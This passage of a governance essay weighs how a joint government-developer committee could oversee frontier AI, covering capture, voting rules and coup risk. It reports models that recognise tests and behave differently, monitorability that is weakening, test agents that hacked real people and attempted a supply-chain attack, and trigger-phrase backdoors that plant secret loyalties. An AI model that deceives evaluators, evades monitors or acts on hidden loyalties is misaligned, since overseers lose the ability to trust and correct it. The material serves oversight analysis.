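A company could also capture the committee through its design, by lobbying for enough votes to block any restriction while knowing that this would weaken oversight. It would then never need to influence officials once the committee started meeting. OpenBrain doesn't appear to have done this in *AI 2027*, where it has seats because the government badly needs its staff.

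Either charge would be hard to prove if the committee's authority came from a contract, because there might be no statute defining the public interest and the company would have helped write the contract's statement of the committee's purpose. The founding document should therefore state that purpose precisely enough for an outsider to tell when a vote departs from it. It could say, for example, that no model stays in internal use while there is unresolved evidence that it sabotaged a safety test. Executives could still vote against the rule, but they could not claim that it meant something else.

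### The argument for company votes

None of this shows that giving a developer votes is a mistake. The case in favour has four premises:

1. The committee needs technical knowledge that only the developer's people have.
2. It has to decide within days, which an outside regulator may be unable to do.
3. The developer will share bad news more willingly with a body in which it has some power.
4. Only the developer can carry out the committee's decisions, and its managers will do so more reliably if they helped to make them.

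Developers do have knowledge that the committee needs, but it is mostly their researchers who have it, and executives would cast the votes. Researchers can explain a test result to the committee without their chief executive having a say in what happens next. Giving developers seats does have an advantage over calling them as witnesses, because a member can tell colleagues that they are asking the wrong questions, while a witness only answers the questions asked. But a member could do this without a vote.

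Speed is a better argument for having executives present than for giving them a vote. Officials imposed the restrictions of summer 2026 within weeks without giving any executive a vote, though these covered only access and release. Suspending a model in internal use is more complicated because it may be running the company's security or its customers' systems, and an executive in the room can say so immediately. But giving executives a vote might slow the decision, since they would have the most to lose from a suspension.

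Giving developers a vote could make them either more or less willing to disclose bad news. An executive who wants to win a vote has a motive to hold back evidence that might lose it. The AEC's commissioners held every vote on the Fermi reactor and still kept their advisers' doubts from the public. But a company with no vote has more to fear from being candid, because officials can respond to bad news however they like. A company with a vote can hope to keep the response moderate.

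However, such candour might last only as long as the responses stayed moderate. If executives report problems because they are confident of blocking a suspension, the officials will hear about dangers but be unable to act on them. A legal duty to report, with protection for employees who go straight to the officials, would not depend on the company's goodwill. But officials would still rely heavily on that goodwill to hear about vague suspicions about a model's goals.

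The last premise is that developers are more likely to obey a committee if they have seats on it. The developer's managers control its staff and computers, so they could carry out an unwelcome order slowly or badly. But an executive who is outvoted may do this just as much as one who never had a vote. People do tend to accept a defeat more readily if they had a fair chance to argue, though a proper hearing might provide most of that benefit without giving the developer a seat. Outside engineers with access to the data centres could also check that the company had followed the order.

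The premises strongly support giving the developer a seat on the committee, but their support for giving it a vote is much weaker. The best remaining argument for votes is that the developer might refuse to join without them. If a contract is all the government can offer, it may have to grant votes to get a committee at all, and that committee could still be better than reading quarterly summaries. This argument depends on bargaining power, so it weakens as the government gains leverage. Congress could create a committee by statute without the company's consent.

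### A voice without a vote

The developer's seats could carry every right except the vote. Its representatives would attend all the meetings, see the same evidence as the officials, and propose alternatives. They could object to a decision in writing, and the officials would have to reply in writing before it took effect, except in an emergency. The company would have to persuade officials to get the decisions it wanted, and the officials could not blame the executives for the result. If the committee made rules for other developers, courts would also be more likely to accept this arrangement than one that gave the company a vote.

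Denying executives a vote has drawbacks. Officials could ignore good advice, for instance by suspending a model that guards the network and leaving the company open to theft. The written record would show who had warned them, but only afterwards. The company might also cooperate less and lobby the President instead. A compromise would be to let executives vote on matters such as budgets and the order of research projects, but not on whether to suspend a model or amend the Spec.

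Taking away developers' votes would do little to reduce their influence on officials' information and outlook. Executives who attended every meeting and supplied most of the evidence could sway a vote among officials almost as easily as one that included developers. The officials would need their own experts. Kwak favours advisers from universities, although the interviews by Wei and colleagues suggest that companies have influence there too. McCarty wants government agencies in complex fields to offer specialists careers that depend less on the industry.

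Some economists would divide oversight among several agencies so that a company had to win over all of them. But Moss and Carpenter point out that, following McCarty's work, dividing scarce expertise may leave each agency less capable and more dependent on the industry. The US government has few people who can test advanced models, so one strong testing body would probably serve it better than several weak ones. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre, but in late 2026 critics began to question its independence from the White House.

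### When politicians bend the overseer

Politicians as well as companies can influence regulation. Stigler noted that regulation gives powerful outsiders a say in an industry's decisions. Politicians made railways keep unprofitable lines open and steered television channels to smaller communities. The public may have welcomed both, but a president could use the same influence to make a developer serve the administration or to silence the developer's overseer.

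The testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

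According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News on 8 November, CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's work, and that its findings might be altered or softened in deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its budget, which is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

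The centre was already in a weak position. In April it hired a director, and the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is evidence against the simple view that companies want their overseer underfunded.

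Neither article reports that anyone changed a finding. The October plan can't explain why publication had stopped by August, but a Commerce Department official told The Information that Kratsios and Cairncross had been invited to help manage the centre six months earlier, so White House involvement may predate the plan. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence shows that the White House had an opportunity to influence the findings, but not that it did. Without published reports, it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether it did. A company could benefit from the new arrangement without having asked for it, since it would need to persuade only the White House to get a finding softened.

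Many people regard the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling at the time of the 2010 Gulf oil spill, as a textbook case of capture by the oil industry. Christopher Carrigan found that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and elected legislators had also pushed it in the industry's direction by giving it potentially incompatible aims. Politicians could push an AI overseer the other way, against developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the interests of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, among others, who might press a regulator to hold back useful models.

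The four premises leave out an argument for company votes based on political pressure. If the President wanted to suppress an alarming test result before an election, executives with votes could object without risking dismissal from a government job. But they might not be very independent either, because a developer may depend on the administration for defence contracts and export approvals. On a committee of five executives and four officials, all nine members might therefore be reluctant to annoy the President.

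A law could give the testing centre's director a fixed term and the centre its own budget. It could also require the centre to send its findings to Congress and the White House on the same day, with secret details in a classified annex. Officials could still work closely with the President's staff, but it would be harder for anyone to hide a bad result.

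## What members can know and how voting rules decide the outcome

Sending the testing centre's findings to Congress and the White House on the same day would protect only findings that already exist. A joint committee also needs people who can investigate a model that runs inside a company and may be deceptive. Its members would rely on company briefings, their own technical staff, outside evaluators, incident reports, whistleblowers and AI advisers. Any of these sources can fail. Even good evidence may not settle the outcome, because the same members with the same opinions can reach opposite decisions under different voting rules.

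### Company briefings and the committee's own staff

Most of the evidence would originate with the developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how thorough a company's account can be. It splits the case that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe into eight claims, the first being that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities. Under limitations, Anthropic concedes that its models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. In another section, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment.

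An official who received a briefing like this would probably remember the overall rating. To challenge it, the official would have to find the weakest claim and then ask the company for the evidence behind it.

The committee's own technical staff would know what to ask and could read the model's logs themselves, but the logs are becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tracked how easily monitors can catch a model doing something undesirable. It found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and are better at omitting specified content from their written reasoning when told to. Monitoring still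 works fairly well when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. If staff found nothing in the logs, that would still be some evidence that the model had behaved well, but weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators from outside the company have less reason to judge its models too favorably, but they usually need its permission to test them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which worried people in the British government. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before release. If a committee depended on voluntary testing, the company could refuse to allow tests of the model the committee was worried about.

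The terms of access also affect what members can know. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August document for METR, the evaluation organisation, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have redacted or vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But reviewers who see only a report can check only whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, and would have trouble noticing a missing test. METR expects better access in future.

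Evaluators also have accidents. In a hacking test that AISI ran in July 2026, AI agents took action against real people who had nothing to do with the task. AISI stopped its most dangerous hacking tests while it tightened the agents' internet access and set up live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it was ready to resume most of its evaluation work by the start of October. Stopping was responsible, but a committee with AISI as its only evaluator would have had to wait or vote without those tests.

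Testing before release may also come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This does not mean that the model believed it was being tested or acted on that belief, but only the other 4% of runs could show how it behaves when it does not consider the possibility.

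A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for the previous model were 72% and 11%. An evaluator who counted only disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling when it was rising.

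Anthropic has tried to get round this by examining its models' internal activity. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of its safety audits, and a judge scored how clearly awareness of being tested had influenced the model's behaviour. The judge connected that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a committee would need to know whether suspecting a test made a model slightly more polite or stopped it from sabotaging research.

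Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, describes the most worrying possibility, which is that a model that can deceive people and recognise tests may behave well only until the tests are over. More capable models will probably be better at hiding this.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study conducted at OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the middle of long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

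A committee that took those test results at face value might therefore have been too cautious. This is only partly reassuring, because a misaligned model that correctly guessed what its evaluators were looking for could give it to them. Besides the pass rate, members could ask how often the model suspected a test, what it thought the test was measuring, and how it behaved in comparable real work. The developer would have to supply the information about real work, since it has the records.

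### Incident reports

An incident report is harder to dispute than a test result because it describes something that happened, but somebody has to notice the incident first. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while collecting material for METR, and found in it a fourth incident, from January.

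The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incident as serious. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding the January case. Its July disclosure was incomplete because its search had been incomplete, and the gap was discovered only because the company was preparing evidence for an outsider. A committee would have had good reason to believe the July report, but it would have been wrong about the number of incidents for at least several days.

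### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can tell a committee what the official reports leave out, including doubts too vague to count as incidents. Whether they do depends on what they think will happen to them if they speak up.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said there had been a "breach of trust" and that its investigation found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

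Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also said the company's communications about the dismissals may have made other staff afraid to disagree openly about safety. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

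The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a real rule while doing safety work in good faith. OpenAI has a legitimate need for secrecy because foreign spies would want information about its models. But the effect on the remaining staff depends on what they believe happened. Employees who are unsure whether they could be fired for talking to an approved evaluator may say less.

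A joint committee would make reporting concerns harder in one way, because a safety researcher who went to the full committee would be reporting to their own bosses, including the chief executive. The committee's rules could let staff report to the government members alone, protect them from dismissal for doing so, and state that sharing confidential information with those members through a secure channel never breaches company policy. The company could still punish an employee who sent the same material to a competitor.

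### AI advisers

Members with too much to read would probably ask an AI model to read it for them. If they used the developer's own model, the committee could end up relying on the system it is supposed to judge, as the members do in *AI 2027*.

A model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence, and so is its answer to a question about what it would do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test behind AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). In the recreated tests, it often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

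Using another developer's model as the adviser would help, since it would be less likely to protect the model under review. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from several providers, so two AI advisers that agree may share a fault. It would be safer to give advisers tasks that a person can check, such as finding every log entry in which a model edited a test file. If members asked an adviser whether the model is safe, they could not verify the answer.

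### What the Institute for Progress recommends

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes 23 measures in a 2026 report on automated AI research, several of which would strengthen these channels. The report responds to "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI company employees. IFP finds that AI companies are making real progress towards automating their research, but that it is less clear how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It does not think the evidence justifies slowing down yet.

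IFP wants Congress to act on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal use. Another bill would cover internal models that show, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research, and a third would strengthen whistleblower protection. IFP also wants new legislation requiring developers to publish their models' Specs. It would let companies decide whether to disclose general scientific measurements, and hopes their employees will press them to do so.

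To give the government its own experts, IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing centre, more than eight times its present budget, and has previously suggested a staff of 184. The centre would have direct access to a senior official and could place its people inside AI companies to observe major research projects and internal use. It could also sign contracts with developers, for example to subsidise computing power for their alignment teams. That would create a conflict of interest, because the centre would be paying for some of the safety work it was meant to judge. The conflict would be much milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's, but a committee would probably want different people to fund the work and to judge it.

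IFP also wants the centre to write guidelines in advance, with thresholds for unacceptable risk in automated research and "if-then" commitments for what happens when a model reaches one. Officials would then consider moving computing power and staff from the riskiest research to safety work, defences or wider use of existing models. Even then, AI could improve much faster than it does today. The centre and industry would also develop hardware and a demonstration data centre that outsiders could verify, so that such limits could be enforced between countries.

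None of the 23 measures is a joint committee. One of IFP's criteria is to avoid new regulatory machinery that someone could misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies, and IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to redirect resources on this scale. But IFP's if-then commitments would also be useful to a committee. If members agree in advance what they will do about a failed sabotage test, they will find it harder to argue later that the test was a bad one.

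### A year of progress between meetings

Even honest and complete reports take time to write, and during an intelligence explosion a lot could change in that time. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, a committee that met weekly would be like a board that meets once a year today. If a board had met in early December 2025 and again in December 2026, the Hugging Face break-in, the summer's restrictions on models and the September accord would all have happened between meetings.

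Suppose a project makes a year of progress every week, and the committee meets on Mondays to discuss papers its staff finished the Thursday before. By the time members discuss the evidence, the project has made nearly seven more months of progress. If they ask for two more weeks of tests, it makes another two years of progress before they get the results. It could make five months of progress within the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline, and a little over two years within California's fifteen-day limit. If an incident went unnoticed from January to August, as Anthropic's did, the project would make about thirty years of progress before anyone noticed.

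These comparisons are imperfect, because a year of algorithmic progress in a week would not bring a year's worth of other changes, and the members would be dealing with the same company and much the same staff as the week before. Nobody has observed a speed-up this large. METR measured a roughly doubled pace on well-defined tasks at Anthropic. At that pace, a weekly meeting would cover about two weeks of progress, which is manageable. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks show its recent models on a faster trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August. In IFP's most concerning scenarios, jumps at least as large as the one in Claude Mythos's hacking ability arrive every week or even every day.

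Meeting daily would help only up to a point, because members need time to understand what they are voting on. It would be better to require a meeting before any successor model starts training or any model gets new powers. A few members could have the authority to suspend a model between meetings, though not to start one. Any approval could also expire after a fixed amount of research, so that the project has to wait if the committee is slow.

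### Ten members and six votes

That last suggestion concerns the default rule, which determines what happens when a committee fails to reach the required majority. An example shows how much this rule matters.

Suppose a committee of ten needs six votes to slow a project down, and otherwise the project continues. If slowing down is right, and each member independently has a 0.7 chance of recognizing this, the chance of at least six correct votes is about 0.85. The committee is therefore more likely to decide correctly than any one of its members. The French mathematician Condorcet described this advantage of majorities in 1785.

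Now suppose that four of the ten members will always vote to proceed. They might be executives, or officials who care only about staying ahead of China. The other six still each have a 0.7 chance of being right, but the committee can now act only if all six are right, and the chance of that is 0.7^6, or about 0.12. The committee therefore fails to act about 88% of the time, even though most of its members are open to persuasion. If one of the six is absent, it cannot act at all.

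Reversing the default rule raises the chance that the project slows down from 0.12 to 0.42, which is still less than even. If six votes are needed to continue, the four need only two more, so the project slows down only when no more than one of the other six gets it wrong. An absence among the six would now make slowing down more likely, because a missing vote always favors the default outcome.

The two rules give different results only when the vote is 5–5. A tie happens about one time in ten with ten open-minded members, but about three times in ten when four votes are fixed, because it then takes only one mistake among the other six. The default rule therefore matters most on a committee that already has a bloc. A 6–4 vote like those in *AI 2027* would go the same way under either rule, but if one member of the majority switched sides, the default would decide the outcome.

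### One briefing for everybody

So far the six members have decided separately. Suppose instead that they all rely on one briefing, which is right 70% of the time. They now all vote the same way, and under the original rule the chance of slowing down rises from 0.12 to 0.70.

Less independent thinking gives a better result here because the four fixed votes mean that the six must be unanimous, and people who read the same document find it easier to agree. If three of them were given a second, equally reliable briefing, the committee's chance of slowing down when it should would fall to 0.49, since both briefings would have to be right. On a committee with no fixed votes, sharing one briefing would lower that chance from 0.85 to 0.70.

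But with one briefing, the outcome depends on who wrote it. If the author left out the most alarming test, so that the briefing was right only 30% of the time, the chance of slowing down would fall to 0.30. The default rule would make no difference, because a block of six decides the matter under either version. The developer could have this much influence by writing the briefing, even without a vote, so deciding whether companies should have votes addresses only part of the problem.

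### The cost of a cautious default

A rule that makes it easier to slow a project down also makes mistaken slowdowns more likely. Suppose a committee has ten members, none with a fixed vote, and continuing is the right decision. Each member independently has a 0.7 probability of recognizing this. If slowing down requires six votes, the probability that the committee wrongly slows the project is 0.05. If continuing requires six votes instead, that probability rises to 0.15. A mistaken slowdown could delay useful medicines or give a less careful rival the lead.

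The table sets out both kinds of mistake, and adds a stricter rule under which continuing takes seven votes.

| Members | Votes required | Chance of slowing when slowing is right | Chance of slowing when continuing is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent | Six to slow | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Ten independent | Six to continue | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Four always proceed, six independent | Six to slow | 0.12 | Under 0.01 |
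| Four always proceed, six independent | Six to continue | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Four always proceed, six independent | Seven to continue | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Four always proceed, six share one briefing | Any of these | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With ten independent members, the reversed, cautious default prevents one kind of mistake exactly as often as it causes the other, so the choice depends on how likely each situation is and how bad each mistake would be. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that slowing is right should prefer the cautious default if wrongly continuing would be more than four times as bad as wrongly slowing. That condition seems fairly easy to meet when a misaligned model could design its successor in the meantime.

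If four members always vote to proceed, the case for the cautious default is much stronger, because it prevents far more mistakes than it causes. The same person should then prefer it even if wrongly continuing were only about a seventh as bad as wrongly slowing. The reverse is true if the four always vote to slow down, because requiring six votes to continue would then stop the project in 88% of the cases where it should go ahead.

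### What the example leaves out

The figure of 0.7 is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. If a model's deception lowered each member's chance of being right to 0.4, a committee of ten independent members would vote to slow down only 17% of the time under the original rule. Voting makes a group more reliable than its members only when each member is more likely to be right than wrong.

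Real members would also talk to each other. Discussion can spread a good argument, but it can also lead everyone to follow whoever speaks first or has the most prestige. If members wrote down a provisional vote before the discussion, the committee could at least see how many had changed their minds.

On a real committee, some disagreements would be about priorities rather than evidence, like part of the one over Agent-4. The example leaves these out, because whenever two of its members disagree, one of them must be mistaken.

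If the committee voted weekly and its six members reconsidered everything from scratch each time, the chance that it would choose to slow down at least once in four votes under the original rule would be 0.39, compared with 0.12 for a single vote. But people who have defended a decision seldom reconsider it from scratch, and at Agent-4's pace the project would make three years of progress between the first vote and the fourth. Whoever sets the agenda could also avoid holding a vote, which under the original rule has the same effect as a committee decision not to slow down.

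The example also doesn't specify what slowing down involves. In *AI 2027* the committee chose to lock the model's memory bank, a compromise that could win votes from members who would never support a full shutdown. If a tied vote defaults to caution, the committee needs to agree on a similar fallback in advance, such as having an older model ready to take over the suspect model's security work.

The default rule can also change what evidence members see, which the example treats as fixed. If the project continues unless six members object, a developer that wants to continue gains by saying little. If the project's approval expires unless six members renew it, the developer has to persuade them, and they can refuse until they see the results of the test they asked for. The developer would still present its most flattering results, but the members' power to refuse would make their staff and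 outside evaluators more likely to get the access they need.

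## Whether a joint committee prevents a seizure of power

A cautious default rule protects against a model that may have goals of its own. But if alignment succeeds and the AI does exactly what its instructions require, the danger comes from whoever gives the instructions. A few people in command of an obedient superintelligence might be able to take over a country, and a joint committee would give ten or twenty people that command.

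### How AI could make a coup easier

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a government has needed help from many people, any of whom could refuse. Soldiers had to follow orders, officials had to keep the ministries running, and police had to arrest people who objected. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for this help, even in an established democracy.

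The report describes three routes to power. A head of state or a general could replace human staff and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them alone. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its models, so that military robots, for example, pass every security test and later join a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, gaining power until nobody could resist them.

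A joint committee would probably help most against secret loyalties, because the officials would have a strong reason to check what the company had put into the model. It would help much less against exclusive access, because the committee's members would be the people with that access.

*AI 2027* describes how a chief executive could turn open authority into secret control. If the Spec tells the models to obey the chief executive, that person can order them to make the next generation secretly and wholeheartedly obedient to him or her personally. This would probably be legal, so a model trained to follow the law might do it. A president could also argue that military AIs should take orders from the commander-in-chief, then invent an excuse that kept a coup from looking flagrantly illegal.

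Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to write and enforce rules against helping with coups, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

The risks from disobedient AI and ambitious people may be linked. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned model to take power itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. If this is right, a committee that prevents a human coup also makes an AI takeover less likely, and a misaligned model would have a motive to encourage any committee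 member who seemed ambitious.

### The argument for a mixed board

The argument that a joint committee is safer than control by a company or a president alone has four premises:

1. The members have rival interests, so they will not all want the same person to take over.
2. No subgroup can direct the AI by itself.
3. Members can see how their colleagues use the AI.
4. If the members collude, someone outside the committee can stop them.

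The more people whose agreement a plotter needs, the more likely it is that one will refuse or go to the press. A chief executive with sole control of a model has nobody to persuade. On the enlarged committee in *AI 2027*, the same executive would have to win over or deceive between nine and nineteen colleagues, some of whom would lose everything if the plot succeeded. This advantage doesn't require especially virtuous members, but it does depend on the plotter needing their agreement and on some of them being willing to refuse or go to the press.

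### Rivals can make deals

People with different interests can still cooperate, and their differences can make it easier for them to trade. The executives might want protection from competitors, while the officials might want help winning elections. Each group could give the other what it wanted at the expense of people outside the committee. The American and Chinese models in the scenario make a similar deal when they divide the resources of space, although neither trusts the other.

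A joint committee also combines two kinds of power that are usually separate. The developer has the AI, while the government has the army, police and courts but, if it relies on the developer, no superintelligence of its own. While the two remain separate, a company planning a takeover has to worry about the state, and a president who wants to misuse the AI faces a company that can refuse or sue. A committee gives the heads of both a regular place to meet and a legitimate reason to keep their discussions secret. It could therefore be more dangerous than keeping them apart if a plot needed both the AI and the state.

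A deal to seize power would be harder to reach if the committee included members with little to gain from it, such as legislators from the opposition party. *AI 2027* similarly suggests that if control passed from the committee to Congress, the larger group would be more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. Larger groups are also slower and leak more, but leaks are an advantage if the members are plotting something.

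### Dismissals and voting rules

Whether a subgroup can direct the AI depends on how many votes it needs and who can dismiss the other members. Suppose a committee has five officials and five executives, and the President wants to amend the Spec so that presidential orders outrank the committee's. The officials all vote for it because they would otherwise lose their jobs. Each executive independently has an even chance of voting for it.

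If six votes are enough to pass the amendment, the President needs only one executive and succeeds about 97% of the time. Requiring all ten members to agree lowers this to about 3%. But if the President can also pressure the executives, and each then has a 90% chance of giving in, the chance that the amendment passes under the unanimity rule rises to 59%.

A unanimity rule also gives no protection if a simple majority can expel members, because six members of a ten-person committee could expel the other four and then vote unanimously. The rule for removing a member therefore has to be at least as strict as the rule for changing the Spec.

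Congress used to be able to protect officials somewhat from presidential pressure by allowing the President to dismiss commissioners of many agencies only for cause. For the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, the permitted causes were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway, and she sued.

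On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, the President must be able to remove the officers who wield it. An agency wields executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and practice.

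In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding the protection of its governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". Roberts also acknowledged that some offices may not carry executive power. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, and did not include agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination.

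A statutory committee that could order a developer to switch off a model would be enforcing a law against a private company, so the President could almost certainly dismiss its government members at will. It would lack a long history like the Federal Reserve's to justify an exception. A committee created by contract would be no safer, because most of its officials would be the President's appointees or people those appointees had chosen. If a statute also made the developer's executives on the committee federal officers, the President could probably dismiss every voting member.

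The Court did not settle whether the President can directly dismiss "inferior officers", whom the head of a department may appoint and supervise, so the committee's chief safety inspector might keep some legal protection that its voting members had lost.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can still require the Senate to confirm members, set a quorum, or require a supermajority. On a board with seats for both parties, a supermajority rule can mean that at least one member of the minority party has to agree. But a president could dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty, so the law would have to base the supermajority on all seats, including empty ones. If a ten-seat committee needed seven votes to approve anything, the six members left after a president dismissed four could not approve anything.

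A quorum requirement protects the public only if the project has to stop when the committee cannot act. If the model keeps running until the committee votes to suspend it, a president could end oversight by dismissing enough members to break the quorum. The Congressional Research Service warns that quorum rules can slow an agency or leave it unable to act, which could be disastrous in an emergency. A committee could avoid most of these problems by requiring many votes to approve a dangerous action and very few to stop one.

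### Shared logs and secret instructions

The shared logs in *AI 2027* would deter a member from asking the AI how to get rid of a colleague, but only if someone could find the request. Agent-4's 300,000 copies work at about 50 times human speed, so if each wrote one page for every hour's worth of human work, the logs would grow by 15 million pages an hour. Members would have to rely on AI assistants to search them. If the assistants were secretly loyal to one faction, they could leave out the relevant page without anyone noticing.

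Logs also record only what happens on the systems that keep them. A member with a private copy of the model could use it to plot without being logged, and two members could make an agreement in person.

A secret loyalty could be even harder to find, because the plotters need not use it until they are ready. A few engineers could add training examples that taught the model to obey a particular person whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The Spec would stay the same, so the committee could approve all of it without knowing whom the model would obey. Auditors would have to examine the training data, the code and the model itself. They could not rely on tests alone, because the model would behave normally until it received the phrase.

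In the scenario, the staff can at first look for hidden loyalties by reading the models' reasoning in English. Safer-3 uses a more advanced design that Safer-2 can understand but people can't, and earlier models oversee each later one in the same way. If somebody planted a loyalty in Safer-2, it could pass from model to model without any person being able to read it. An audit would be most valuable before Safer-2 started designing its successor, while outsiders could still check the evidence themselves.

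The people who run the computers are another weak point. A committee's vote has no effect until an administrator loads a model or changes its permissions. If one administrator can do this alone, so can anyone who bribes or threatens that administrator. The computers should therefore enforce the voting rule by blocking major changes that lack separate authorisations from the company and the government, and ideally from an outside body as well.

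### Help from outside

Courts and Congress could stop a united committee only if they learned of the plot in time and people still obeyed them. A judge can order a committee to give up control of a model, but relies on marshals, officials and, as a last resort, soldiers to carry out the order. If AI systems controlled by the committee have replaced those people, the judge can do very little to enforce the order.

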